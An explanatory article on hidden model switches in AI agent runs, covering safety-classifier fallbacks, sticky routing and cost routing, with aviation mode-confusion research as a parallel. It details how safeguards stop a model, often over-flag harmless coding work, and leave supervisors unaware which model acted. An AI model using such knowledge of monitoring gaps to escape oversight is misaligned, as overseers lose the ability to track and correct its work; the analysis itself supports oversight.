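# Hidden model handoffs in autonomous agent loops and the mode confusion they create

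## Agent loops, safety fallbacks and the question of who acted

An AI agent consists of a language model and software that lets the model open files, run commands, search the web, and look at the results before choosing what to do next. A single run can take hundreds of such steps. Often one model takes all of them, as people tend to assume, but some AI products change the model partway through. One reason is safety. When an automated check stops the first model from answering, a second model, usually a less capable one, answers instead and may continue the task. A model handoff is any point in a run where one model stops producing the steps and another continues.

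Many handoffs are disclosed to someone. The provider's server may report the switch to the software that runs the agent, while the person who started the run gets no notice. "Hidden" therefore always means hidden from a particular party. Researchers who study cockpits, ships and cars call a mismatch between the mode an observer believes a system is in and its actual mode "mode confusion". An unnoticed change of model seems at least related to that problem, though how closely depends on how the handoff works.

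### The loop and its parts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop, the cycle at the centre of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The software sends the model the user's request, along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The software carries out any tool call, appends the output to the earlier text and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. One pass through the loop is a step.

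Developers often call the software that runs the loop a harness or scaffold. "Orchestrator" is a broader term, since the same software may call several models and direct several agents. Anthropic's testing guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent" to mean the harness and the model working together. In that sense, the agent can stay the same while its model changes, so "the agent did it" does not identify which model acted.

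A run's trajectory is the full sequence of its messages, actions and results. Some developers call this a transcript or trace. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome. An agent may report in its last message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

An agent can also start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of the task. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains that a subagent normally starts with a fresh conversation. It receives the parent agent's instructions, some standing project notes and tool descriptions. It returns only its final message, so the parent's conversation doesn't include the files it opened or the commands it ran. If the model changes inside a subagent, the parent may receive a finished report with no sign of the change.

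### What a model has to go on

A language model keeps no memory of a run between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes an interface that is stateless by default, so the orchestrator has to send the whole conversation with every request. Codex does the same, and Bolin explains that this is partly to support customers who do not want OpenAI to retain their data. At step 17 of a run, the model receives the user's request and the record of the first 16 steps, and it has to infer from that text what has happened so far. It can look for more evidence, for example by reading the project's change history, but whatever it finds also reaches it as text in the context, the material supplied for that call.

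The context does not reliably show who wrote each message. Messages have roles, such as "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's, but a role does not identify the author. Anthropic notes that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", its family of models, and that developers can write them by hand. The name of the model that produced a reply comes back in a separate field from the content, and the orchestrator copies the content but not the name into the next request. Unless somebody adds a note, a model that joins at step 17 gets the first 16 steps in much the same form as if it had taken them itself.

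Long runs lose detail as well. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, and a run with many tool calls can fill it. The usual remedy is compaction. In the version Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns of the conversation. From then on the model works from the summary, even if the orchestrator has kept the original messages elsewhere.

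### Safety classifiers and fallbacks

A safety classifier is an automated check that can stop a model from answering a request flagged as risky. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes its classifiers as "smaller, automated AI systems" that detect when a user asks Claude Fable 5, a highly capable model, for restricted biology work, or when the model's output is harmful. When a classifier fires, the provider can refuse the request or use a safety fallback, which sends the request to another model with less ability in the sensitive field for an answer.

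The requested model is the one the user or orchestrator asked for, and the serving model is the one that produced a given step. They are the same in most steps. Like vendors, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this distinction. Its testing tool, Inspect, records both names whenever a fallback model serves a reply, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

A fallback is weak evidence that anyone asked for something dangerous, because classifiers often stop harmless work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026 it released an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. For cybersecurity, Anthropic says that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 can help with routine tasks but advises users to expect high fallback rates.

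The user doesn't have to type anything unusual to trigger a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* notes that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Agents are highly exposed to this because much of their context may come from tools rather than a person. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, a manual page for the coding agent Claude Code, warns that a fallback can happen on the first request of a session. That request already includes project notes and the state of the code repository, and security or biology material in the repository can be enough to trigger a fallback.

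One fallback can also affect many later steps. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes sticky routing, in which the server records which model took over and sends later requests in that conversation straight to it. This spares the customer from paying for attempts that the classifier would predictably stop again. The record lasts about an hour, but Anthropic does not guarantee the routing, so developers have to be ready for the requested model to return at any time.

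### Three other reasons for a handoff

Models also change for reasons unrelated to risky content, such as outages. In Claude Code, a developer can list up to three backup models for when the first choice is overloaded or unavailable. According to Anthropic, a switch to a backup lasts only for the current turn, so the user's next message goes to the original model. But after a safety fallback in the same product, the session stays on the fallback model until the user switches back. On Anthropic's API, only a classifier's decision triggers the safety fallback, and an overload returns an error to the orchestrator instead.

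Agent loops also switch models to save money. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts each task with an expensive, capable model and uses a small detector to check its progress after every turn. When the detector predicts that a cheaper model can manage the rest, that model takes over and finishes the task. Across 11 pairs of models and two sets of test tasks, this cut the cost of model calls by 65.9% on average and largely preserved accuracy. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) tests both downshifts (moves to a less capable model) and escalations (moves to a more capable one) in coding agents.

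Finally, the user may choose another model, in Claude Code by typing a command. This is the one case in which the user normally has to know about the change. But Claude Code also has a setting under which one model plans the work and a cheaper one carries it out. The user picks the setting once, and the software switches models when planning ends, at a moment the user doesn't choose.

These causes need separate treatment because they trigger handoffs at different points in the work. A cost router is meant to switch models at a good moment. The handoffs that worked for Li and colleagues tended to come after the capable model had built something substantial and had feedback from running or inspecting it, with mostly local repairs and checks left to do. The timing of an outage has no particular relation to the task. A safety fallback happens when sensitive material is in the context, so it can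 hand the work to the weaker model just as the agent reaches a security problem. Its timing doesn't depend on whether the remaining work is easy, so good results from well-timed, cost-saving handoffs are not evidence that safety fallbacks will also go well.

### A constructed example

In this invented example, a software team asks an agent to upgrade the library that handles logins on its website. The team's own orchestrator requests model A for every step, and its developer has also turned on safety fallback, with the less capable model B as the substitute. Developers have to turn on fallback themselves in Anthropic's programming interface, whereas Anthropic says automatic switching is on by default in its apps. The run takes 40 steps.

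| Steps | Serving model | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | A | The agent studies the code and begins the upgrade |
| 17 | B | The agent reads a security notice about the library; a classifier stops A, and B answers |
| 18–29 | B | Sticky routing sends each request straight to B |
| 30–40 | A | The orchestrator has shortened the context; A serves again and finishes the job |

A week later, somebody finds a bug in the login code.

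Anthropic does not describe this exact sequence, but its account of sticky routing makes A's return at step 30 likely. The server recognises a conversation by a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its earlier part. Once a summary has replaced the old messages, the hash no longer matches, and the server tries A first. The full text of the security notice has probably gone from the context as well, so there is less to trigger the classifier. A gap of more than an hour between two requests could also end the sticky routing. In Claude Code itself, however, B would stay until a person changed the setting.

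A served 27 steps and B served 13. A classifier intervened in only one of those 13. The two handoffs were a downshift at step 17 and an escalation at step 30, and nobody on the team ordered either at the time.

When B took over at step 17, it had the record of A's actions and their results, but not A's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, none of the permitted fallback models can read the reasoning of the model that the classifier stopped. If A had decided at step 9 to leave an old function alone for a good reason, and had not put that reason in a visible message, B would have had to guess it. A faced a similar difficulty at step 30, when it received a summary that covered 13 steps it had not taken. Whether A could tell those steps from its own depends on what the summary contained.

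The orchestrator was better placed to detect the handoffs. It requested model A 40 times, and 13 of the replies listed B in the model field. But if the software never compares the model it requested with the one that replied, it will run to the end as if A had answered every request.

The supervisor is the person on the team who answers for the result. A user of Anthropic's apps would have seen a notice about the switch and a label on the reply. In a run through the team's own orchestrator, the supervisor sees only what the developer decided to show, which may be no more than the configured model, A, and a message that the upgrade is complete. A supervisor who learned at step 17 that B had taken over might have checked the login code more closely or stopped the run.

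A week later, the investigator has to trace the bug to its source. The faulty lines may date from A's first stretch, from B's, or from A's second. They may also have more than one source, since a mistake at step 20 can affect everything the agent does afterwards. The investigator needs to know which model served each step, and whether the records show this depends on what the orchestrator saved. The reply at step 17 has a marker in its content that names both models. The replies at steps 18 to 29 have no marker, because no classifier stopped A at those steps. If the team kept the content of the messages but not the model field, the investigator can see that B took over at step 17 but not how many steps it served.

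## How a safety fallback replaces the model during a task

The table in the login example shows the change from model A to model B as one row, but on Anthropic's API the change takes several steps. The orchestrator sends the conversation once and gets one reply. In between, Anthropic's servers stop the first attempt, pick a substitute model and run the request again. How they do this determines how much of A's unfinished work reaches B and how long B stays in use.

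### From the check to the second attempt

The classifiers check what the model reads, including content the user never typed, and what it writes, so they can stop a reply before it starts or partway through.

Anthropic sets the classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says Fable 5's is much larger than in any earlier launch. A cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added at the end of June 2026 flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which make up most of a coding agent's work.

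Anthropic's documents describe the model as declining a flagged request, although the classifier makes the decision. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, distinguish this from a refusal that comes from the model itself. The API reports both in the same way, as a normal, successful response with "refusal" as the reason the reply ended. The response usually names a category too. In late November 2026 Anthropic listed five:

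- cybersecurity, such as help with malware
- biology, such as dangerous laboratory methods
- the development of competing AI models
- attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning
- other areas of Anthropic's usage policy

The guide by Bricken and colleagues, published at Fable 5's launch in June, had only the cybersecurity, biology and reasoning categories.

Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's apps but not on its API, where a customer without it gets only the refusal. The API has no account-wide setting for fallback, so every request must include its own fallback instruction. Bricken and colleagues warn that retry buttons and the code that sends tool results back to the model often build their own requests and can leave the instruction out. An orchestrator may then fall back at one step and stop at another because different parts of its code sent the requests.

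A customer who opts in can let Anthropic choose the substitute, which it recommends for most categories, or name up to three models for the API to try in order. Each named model must be on Anthropic's list of permitted targets for the requested model. The API runs the same request on the first substitute. If that model's classifiers also stop the request, the API tries the next model. If every model declines, the customer receives the last refusal.

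The substitute also has to be available. If it is overloaded, or the customer has used up their allowance for it, the API skips the attempt and returns the original refusal with the name of a model to try later. So the same flagged request can lead to a handoff or a refusal, depending on whether the substitute is available at the time.

### Which model takes over

The substitute model depends on the subject of the flagged request. The pairs below apply in Anthropic's apps and come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and two Anthropic help articles, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

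| Requested model | Flagged cybersecurity request goes to | Flagged biology request goes to | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | November 2026 |
| Fable 5.1, Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | October 2026 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | October 2026 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | October 2026 |

The substitute usually ranks below the next-best model. A cybersecurity request to Fable 5.2, for example, goes to Opus 4.8, skipping Opus 5.5 and Opus 5. Anthropic says it sets safeguards for each model and category according to what the model can do, so it picks a substitute partly for what that model cannot do in the sensitive field. This is a problem for software work because the skills needed to attack a login system overlap heavily with those needed to repair one, so a substitute that is worse at attacking is probably also worse at repairing.

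Flagged requests about developing advanced AI models go from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, which has no classifier for them. Both models block attempts to extract their internal reasoning, with no fallback. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, such attempts went to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. By late November, Anthropic's API documentation recommended no substitute for that category. Among the smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 can fall back to Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, and Haiku 5.5 has no fallback on Anthropic's servers.

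At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that changed its behaviour without switching to another model. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, quotes Anthropic's description of it. For a narrow set of requests about building advanced AI models, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or making small changes to its weights. The user would not see this, and anyone who compared the requested model with the serving model at every step would have found them identical. By October 2026, Anthropic listed these requests among those that visibly fall back to another model.

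### What reaches the fallback model

In the simplest case, the request is declined before the original model (A) produces any output. The fallback model (B) receives the same request from the orchestrator, including the instructions, tool descriptions, messages and tool results, and writes the whole reply. Actions the agent has already taken outside the conversation are not undone, so if A edited a file at step 12, B finds the edited file.

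When the model declines partway through a reply, the result depends on how the orchestrator receives replies. The server can stream the reply, sending each piece as the model writes it, or wait and send the whole reply once it is finished.

| | Decline before output | Decline in mid-output, streaming | Decline in mid-output, no streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model's text | There is none | Stays in the reply, and the fallback model continues from it | Left out of the reply, and the fallback model never gets it |
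| First model's thinking and tool calls in that reply | There are none | Stay in the reply, but the fallback model does not get them | Left out |
| Author of the reply | Fallback model | Both models | Fallback model |

Suppose the classifier stops A at step 17, after A has written "This login check is unsafe for two reasons" and explained one of them. If the orchestrator uses streaming, B receives that passage and continues it. B has to supply a second reason with no record of what A's would have been, and the finished paragraph reads as if one model wrote it. Without streaming, B starts over and may find three reasons or none. Streaming saves more of A's work, but it also makes B continue an argument it didn't start.

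Anthropic has changed how it handles a streamed request that the first model declines before producing any output. In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues described the retry on a fallback model as "invisible" because the stream began with the fallback model's answer and contained no event marking the switch. By late November, Anthropic was placing a marker that named both models at the start of such a reply.

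After a mid-output fallback, the orchestrator has to edit the reply before sending it back with the next request. It keeps the text from both models, the marker in its original position, and everything after the marker. It removes the first model's thinking from before the marker and its calls to the customer's own tools. It keeps the first model's calls to tools that run on Anthropic's servers only if they have a result.

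The fallback drops the customer's tool calls because, as Bricken and colleagues point out, a call that breaks off halfway is incomplete data that software cannot read. If A was partway through a call to run the login tests, that call disappears, and whether the tests run then depends on B. An orchestrator that carries out tool calls as soon as they arrive, without waiting for the reply to end, might already have performed an action that no longer appears in the conversation.

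The larger loss is the first model's thinking, which no permitted fallback model can read. A model writes this reasoning in separate blocks before its visible answer or between tool calls. Anthropic's restriction covers these blocks throughout the conversation, including those from steps that no classifier flagged. The API omits them from the fallback model's input without returning an error or charging for them.

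The restriction mostly works in one direction. Every Claude model can read thinking from Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 can read only its own thinking and that of models of roughly the same age or older. The agent therefore loses access to its earlier reasoning when it switches to the fallback model, but can regain most of it when the requested model returns. The requested model can then read both its own earlier thinking and the fallback model's, provided that the orchestrator has kept the thinking blocks and has not altered the messages before them. The orchestrator has to drop the thinking in any reply that broke off in the middle, so the requested model can't read that part.

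At step 30 of the login example, A could not reread its reasoning from step 9 because the orchestrator had started sending a summary instead of the old messages.

A fallback can also turn off thinking. Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that lets it think between tool calls, which Sonnet 5 does not support. When a request that uses this setting falls back under the current version of the feature, Sonnet 5 runs with thinking turned off. The agent then runs on a less capable model that does no separate reasoning before it answers.

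### How long the fallback model stays

Sticky routing lasts about an hour. During that time, the server doesn't run the requested model on later requests that carry a fallback instruction. In the example, B therefore takes its 12 further steps on the assumption that A would be stopped again, which the server doesn't check at each step.

Anthropic describes the routing as best-effort, so a long run can switch models several times. Model selection is steadier in Anthropic's apps, because the user decides when to switch back.

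Customers can also handle the fallback in their own code. Anthropic's software development kits include a component that catches a refusal, resends the request to the next model on the customer's list and records which model accepted it. Later requests that share the record go to that model, so the developer controls how long the switch lasts. If the developer starts a new record halfway through a task, the next request goes to the originally requested model. The component works on every platform that offers the models, including cloud services that lack the server-side version.

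Developers who write the retry themselves must also decide how to handle a model that declines partway through its reply. According to *Fallback credit*, the retry can sometimes include the first model's partial reply, and the new model continues from where it broke off. In other cases the new model has to start over. If tools on Anthropic's servers already ran during the interrupted reply, continuing preserves their results, while starting over runs them, and charges for them, a second time.

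### Why only the affected subagent switches

A classifier's decision applies to one request. Each subagent sends its own requests in its own conversation, so a refusal to one subagent is no reason to switch the others to the fallback model. Bricken and colleagues state that in both the API and Claude Code, only the agent that received the refusal switches, and the rest of the session continues as before.

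Anthropic notes that the fallback instruction does not carry over to model calls made from inside a tool, which is how subagents often start. A subagent without its own instruction gets the refusal, so its parent may receive nothing useful from it even if the parent has a working fallback.

Suppose an agent running on Fable 5.2 sends out five subagents to examine different parts of a website's code. One of them reads a report about a security flaw, and the safety fallback switches it to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The parent agent later combines five sets of findings. Four come from Fable 5.2, but the set covering the part of the code where security matters most comes at least partly from Opus 4.8.

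A switch in the main conversation may also affect subagents. In Claude Code, a subagent can inherit its model from the session, and Anthropic explains that the software looks up the session's current model when the subagent starts. Anthropic is describing what happens when a user changes models by hand. If the same lookup applies after a safety fallback, which seems likely, every inheriting subagent that starts afterwards begins on the weaker model, even though no classifier has flagged any of its requests. Subagents already running would keep their current model.

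### How often fallbacks happen

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards trigger a fallback in less than 5% of Fable sessions on average.

That figure is of limited use for agents because it counts all sessions together, whether they consist of a single question or a day's work. If each step carried an independent 0.1% chance of a fallback, a run of 40 steps would have about a 4% chance of at least one, and a run of 400 steps about 33%. Real fallbacks are not independent, since they depend on the subject. An agent repairing a login system should trigger many more than one tidying a spreadsheet, which should trigger very few.

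The figure is also out of date. A few weeks later, Anthropic added another cybersecurity classifier, which increased the number of mistaken flags, and in August it released an update that sharply reduced biology fallbacks. Opus 5, released in July, has less restrictive cybersecurity classifiers that intervene roughly 85% less often than Fable 5's, according to the news site VKTR.

An agent benchmark gives a rough idea of how often safeguards divert responses on harder tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports results for Fable 5 in Claude Code on Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a plain average over all tasks, about 15% of the tasks involved a diversion. That estimate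 is about three times Anthropic's ceiling for sessions, although benchmark tasks are not typical work.

Anthropic charges for a refusal before any output in the biology, AI-development and reasoning categories, on the grounds that it measures few false alarms there. It does not charge for one in cybersecurity, so false alarms, and therefore mistaken fallbacks, are presumably more common in that category. Coding agents are also more likely to trigger it than any other category.

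### OpenAI's rerouting and its later checks

OpenAI built a similar mechanism into Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes a monitor that covers prompts, tool calls and outputs. A fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model classifies it as low-risk, high-risk but possibly defensive, or plainly harmful. OpenAI uses the results for several purposes, including sending some high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

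The substitute for GPT-5.3-Codex was GPT-5.2. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, writes that Codex reroutes the entire request to GPT-5.2. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model*, an automated summary of OpenAI's material from July 2026, names the same two models.

OpenAI tested the slower model on a deliberately difficult set of examples, filled with borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version. It reports that the model caught 77.8% of the user prompts and 88.8% of the model responses that it should have flagged. But only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged, and 24.1% of the responses, belonged in the high-risk or harmful classes. The rest were false alarms, though the rate in everyday use may be quite different. OpenAI says it accepted the lower precision in order to miss fewer dangerous requests, which is much the same trade as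 Anthropic's safety margin.

OpenAI also tracks risk across an account over time, and users who often do high-risk security work have to verify their identity to keep the advanced capabilities. A restriction may therefore be partly due to work that somebody did days earlier in another project. Anthropic's sticky routing, by contrast, follows a single conversation.

As of late June 2026, an OpenAI help page described a different procedure for GPT-5.6. A flagged request in Codex waits while an additional automated check runs. If the response passes, the same model continues; otherwise, the user sees a message that the content cannot be shown. During the wait, the user may be offered an optional retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI states that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". If an account has many recent flags, every request it sends to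 the larger GPT-5.6 models may get the extra check, whatever the subject.

For an unattended agent, this replaces the handoff with a delay. Nobody is there to accept the offer, so the run waits and then either continues on the same model or is blocked. The person in charge may lose time but won't return to find that a weaker model has done half the work. Anthropic's default keeps the task moving but hands it to another model.

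Codex's rerouting to GPT-5.2 applies to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 describes the delay instead, so the older design is a poor guide to how Codex treats newer models. For the API, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, current in late November 2026 and covering GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, describes errors and temporary loss of access, with no substitute model. For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, the error can arrive in the middle of a streamed reply. If an agent changes models after such an error, the customer's own orchestrator has made the switch.

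## What research on cockpits, ships and cars found about mode confusion

Someone supervising an agent when its model changes needs to know how the agent is behaving now and what it will do next. Aviation researchers have studied much the same task since airliners gained computers that could fly most of a route by themselves. Their definitions and experiments concern machines with a fixed set of documented modes, so they may not fully apply to AI models.

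### Modes and errors about them

A mode is a state in which an automated system follows a particular set of behaviours. A word processor in insert mode pushes existing text along as a person types, while in overwrite mode it replaces that text. A mode error is an action that suits one mode but is taken while the system is in another, such as continuing to type after hitting the Insert key by accident.

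*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA by Sarter and Woods (1993), repeats the psychologist Donald Norman's recipe for getting people to make more errors, which is to "change the rules" so that they have to do the same thing differently in different modes. A later textbook chapter, *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, describes mode error as a joint breakdown of person and machine, in which the user has lost track of the mode and the machine interprets the same input differently in different modes.

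The early research dealt mostly with simple devices such as word processors, which changed only in response to an input, so a person who was wrong about the mode did no harm until they acted. The flight management system of a modern airliner, by contrast, can fly the aircraft from takeoff to landing and offers at least five ways to change altitude. It can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or when the pilot is about to put the aircraft into an unsafe state, so a pilot can make an error by doing nothing. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, call a change of mode without an explicit command from the operator an indirect mode change.

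Sarter and Woods therefore argued that the older idea of mode error was too narrow. Their paper within the report, "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?", defines mode awareness as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate the behaviour of an automated system. By this definition, a pilot who can name the current mode but can't say what the aircraft will do next has only partial mode awareness. An automation surprise happens when the system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did. Mode confusion can last for hours before it leads to a surprise.

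Sarter and Woods illustrate the danger with the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore, India. The pilot had put the aircraft into a mode called Open Descent without realising it. In this mode the engines go to idle, and the automation holds the selected speed by adjusting the pitch of the nose but does not enforce any altitude limits the crew has programmed. A pilot could select Open Descent by pulling the altitude knob or, in some circumstances, the speed knob. Choosing a lower altitude also activated the mode if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was that close to the target, so he had no reason to expect a mode change and probably wasn't watching for one. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

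### What pilots missed in the simulator

Sarter and Woods ran an experiment with 20 airline pilots to find out how common such gaps were. Fourteen had flown highly automated airliners, for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six had nearly finished training for them. Each pilot flew a 60-minute scenario in a Boeing 737-300 trainer, with an instructor acting as both the second pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built in events and questions to test whether the pilot knew what the automation was doing.

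Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a landing approach. On seven other tasks, more than 14 pilots showed gaps, and most of these tasks involved unusual situations or predicting what the automation would do.

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would stop the aircraft at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, drives the throttles to takeoff power and will push them forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step, and only three of them recognised the omission when asked about it directly. The other four gave the right answer at once, but one of them thought it was just standard procedure and did not know the reason for it. In the debriefing, 15% of the pilots could describe how the autothrottle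 works during takeoff but had not applied this when asked how to stop the aircraft. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge.

The pilots also had trouble predicting mode changes. Five could name the two most important mode indications that appear during the takeoff run, three could name none, and only one could predict the whole sequence. Five knew the altitude at which the go-around mode, used for abandoning a landing, becomes available.

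The clearest example of a missed change came during the landing approach, when the researchers cut off the glideslope signal, a radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indicator and the guidance bars vanished from the main display, while the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display and the researchers did not time the delays precisely. The researchers concluded that removing an indication may be a poor way to signal a fault. About half of the pilots could explain what the loss of the signal meant.

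Experience helped in some respects. Five of the six newcomers forgot at least once to activate a mode that would act on a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But even experienced pilots had gaps in their knowledge that they weren't aware of. One participant said in the debriefing, "I never knew that I did not know this." A pilot can work around an unfamiliar mode for years by sticking to a few well-practised methods.

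The researchers deliberately chose situations that would expose weaknesses, so these percentages don't estimate how often pilots lose track of a mode on ordinary flights. Many of the results also come from answers to questions, which measure what pilots know better than what they notice. A question may even make pilots seem more aware than they are, since it reminds them of a mode they might not have thought about.

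Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence of what pilots watch. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, cite a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues in which 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator while the researchers recorded their eye movements. The pilots monitored basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the mode indications, and they often missed automatic mode changes. At other times they looked at an indication without understanding what it meant for the aircraft. Mumaw and Billman conclude that looking at an indication does not guarantee awareness or understanding of it. An operator may also be aware of information without having looked directly at it.

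### Six design flaws

Sarter and Woods trace the problems to pilots' faulty or incomplete mental models of the automation and to displays that make its behaviour hard to follow. The two can reinforce each other, because a pilot who gets poor feedback has little chance to discover that their understanding is wrong.

The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson and her colleagues identified six categories of design features that lead to mode confusion. Rodriguez and colleagues, including Leveson, list all six and work through examples of indirect mode changes and inconsistent behaviour. The examples below of ambiguous interfaces, authority limits and side effects come from Sarter and Woods.

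| Design flaw | Meaning | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The same input or display can mean different things | A descent of 2,500 feet per minute and a descent angle of 2.5 degrees look almost the same on one display |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Similar situations call for different actions | The pilot must act when the aircraft is too fast, but the automation corrects the speed when it is too slow |
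| Indirect mode change | The mode changes without a command from the operator | The automation interrupts a descent because the aircraft is too fast |
| Operator authority limit | The system restricts or overrides what the operator can do | The autothrottle restores takeoff power after the pilot pulls the throttles back |
| Unintended side effect | A command does something more than the operator intended | Selecting a lower altitude near the target also activates Open Descent |
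| Lack of feedback | The operator gets too little information about the mode | The mode display stays the same when the automation interrupts the descent |

Two of these flaws can occur in the same event, as in the interrupted descent described by Rodriguez and colleagues. An aircraft descends along a programmed path, and the pilot is supposed to apply the speed brakes if it flies more than five knots above its target speed. If the aircraft keeps gaining speed and exceeds a speed limit while still 750 feet above the altitude where the limit applies, the flight management system changes the target altitude and levels the aircraft off. It resumes the descent when the speed falls to three knots below the limit.

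The mode display does not change during any of this. The pilot sees only a message about the speed limit, which appears and later disappears. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest announcing when the descent stops and when it starts again. The mode would still change without a command, but the pilot would be less likely to miss it.

The researchers started from a pilot's guide for the MD-11 airliner and invented many details of their example system, so the example shows how their method finds a flaw and is not evidence that the real MD-11 has one. They also compared the behaviour a reader of the guide would expect with the system's specification, and the two gave different conditions for the change from cruise to early descent. A pilot who learned such a guide perfectly would therefore still have the wrong mental model of the system.

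*A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) reports Hourizi and Johnson's argument that avoiding mode confusion alone will not do much to reduce crashes. They see the underlying problem as a "knowledge gap", in which the user does not perceive enough to track the system's mode. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Leveson's six flaws already include a lack of feedback. But the difference affects which remedies work, because removing modes won't help a pilot who still cannot see what the automation is doing.

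### A formal definition

Bredereke and Lankenau complain that researchers used "mode" and "mode confusion" with different meanings, and sometimes without defining them. Their own definition treats the machine as a black box, because its user cannot see its internal states. Two states belong to different modes only if the machine may behave differently from then on in a way that matters for safety. The definition is meant for machines that a person and an automatic controller operate together, such as aircraft, cars and robotic wheelchairs. Whether a robotic wheelchair's wheels are about to turn by 30 or 35 degrees makes no difference to whether it avoids obstacles, so for that purpose the two states belong to the same mode.

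The definition uses a few terms from a mathematical language for describing processes:

- An event is something observable, such as a press of a button.
- A trace is a sequence of events that can occur.
- A failure is a pair (s, X), which means that after the trace s the machine may refuse all the events in the set X.
- A mode is a potential future behaviour, which the definition represents as a set of failures.

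Let M be the safety-relevant part of the user's mental model, and let P be the safety-relevant behaviour of the machine and its surroundings as the user perceives it. There is no mode confusion if both of these conditions hold:

traces(P) ⊆ traces(M)

failures(P) ⊆ failures(M)

The first condition means nothing can happen that the user's model rules out. The second means the machine always does what the user's model requires. If either condition fails, there is mode confusion.

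Suppose a door has a button and a clock. Pressing the button opens the door in day mode, but in night mode it sets off an alarm and the door stays shut. Between two presses, the clock switches the door from day mode to night mode with no sound or light. The user believes the door has only one mode, in which every press opens it.

In the user's model, M, only "open" can follow ⟨press⟩, and the machine cannot refuse it. But the perceived behaviour, P, includes the trace ⟨press, alarm⟩, which M does not include, so the first condition fails. P also includes the failure (⟨press⟩, {open}), because in night mode the machine refuses to open the door after a press. M does not include that failure, so the second condition fails too.

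Suppose instead that there is no alarm, and that in night mode the button sticks after one press and nothing else happens. The user's model allows every sequence of events they can observe, up to the point where the sequence stops, so the first condition holds. Only the second condition detects the problem. The definition includes refusals because people can also be surprised when something doesn't happen.

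The user's belief becomes wrong as soon as the clock switches, because the machine will now behave differently from what the user expects. The difference only becomes visible when someone presses the button, which may not happen until morning.

One way to remove the confusion is to tell the user that the door has a night mode, without providing any way to see when it is active. The user's model then allows either result after a press, and P satisfies both conditions. Bredereke and Lankenau accept this, arguing that people who know what they don't know will not be surprised. But the user still cannot predict whether the next press will open the door, so they lack mode awareness in Sarter and Woods's sense. Freedom from mode confusion is therefore a weaker standard than mode awareness.

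The other way is to add a lamp that lights up when the clock switches, and to explain it to the user. The user can then expect an open door before the lamp lights and an alarm afterwards. But a user who doesn't notice the lamp can still be confused. Bredereke and Lankenau account for this by modelling the user's senses separately, as a step between what happens and what the user perceives.

Software can check the two conditions automatically if someone has written down the user's mental model, which researchers can derive from training material, interviews or observation. But a written model may not capture what a person fails to think of under pressure. The pilots who described the autothrottle correctly in the debriefing would probably have passed this check, even though they had left out the essential step before takeoff.

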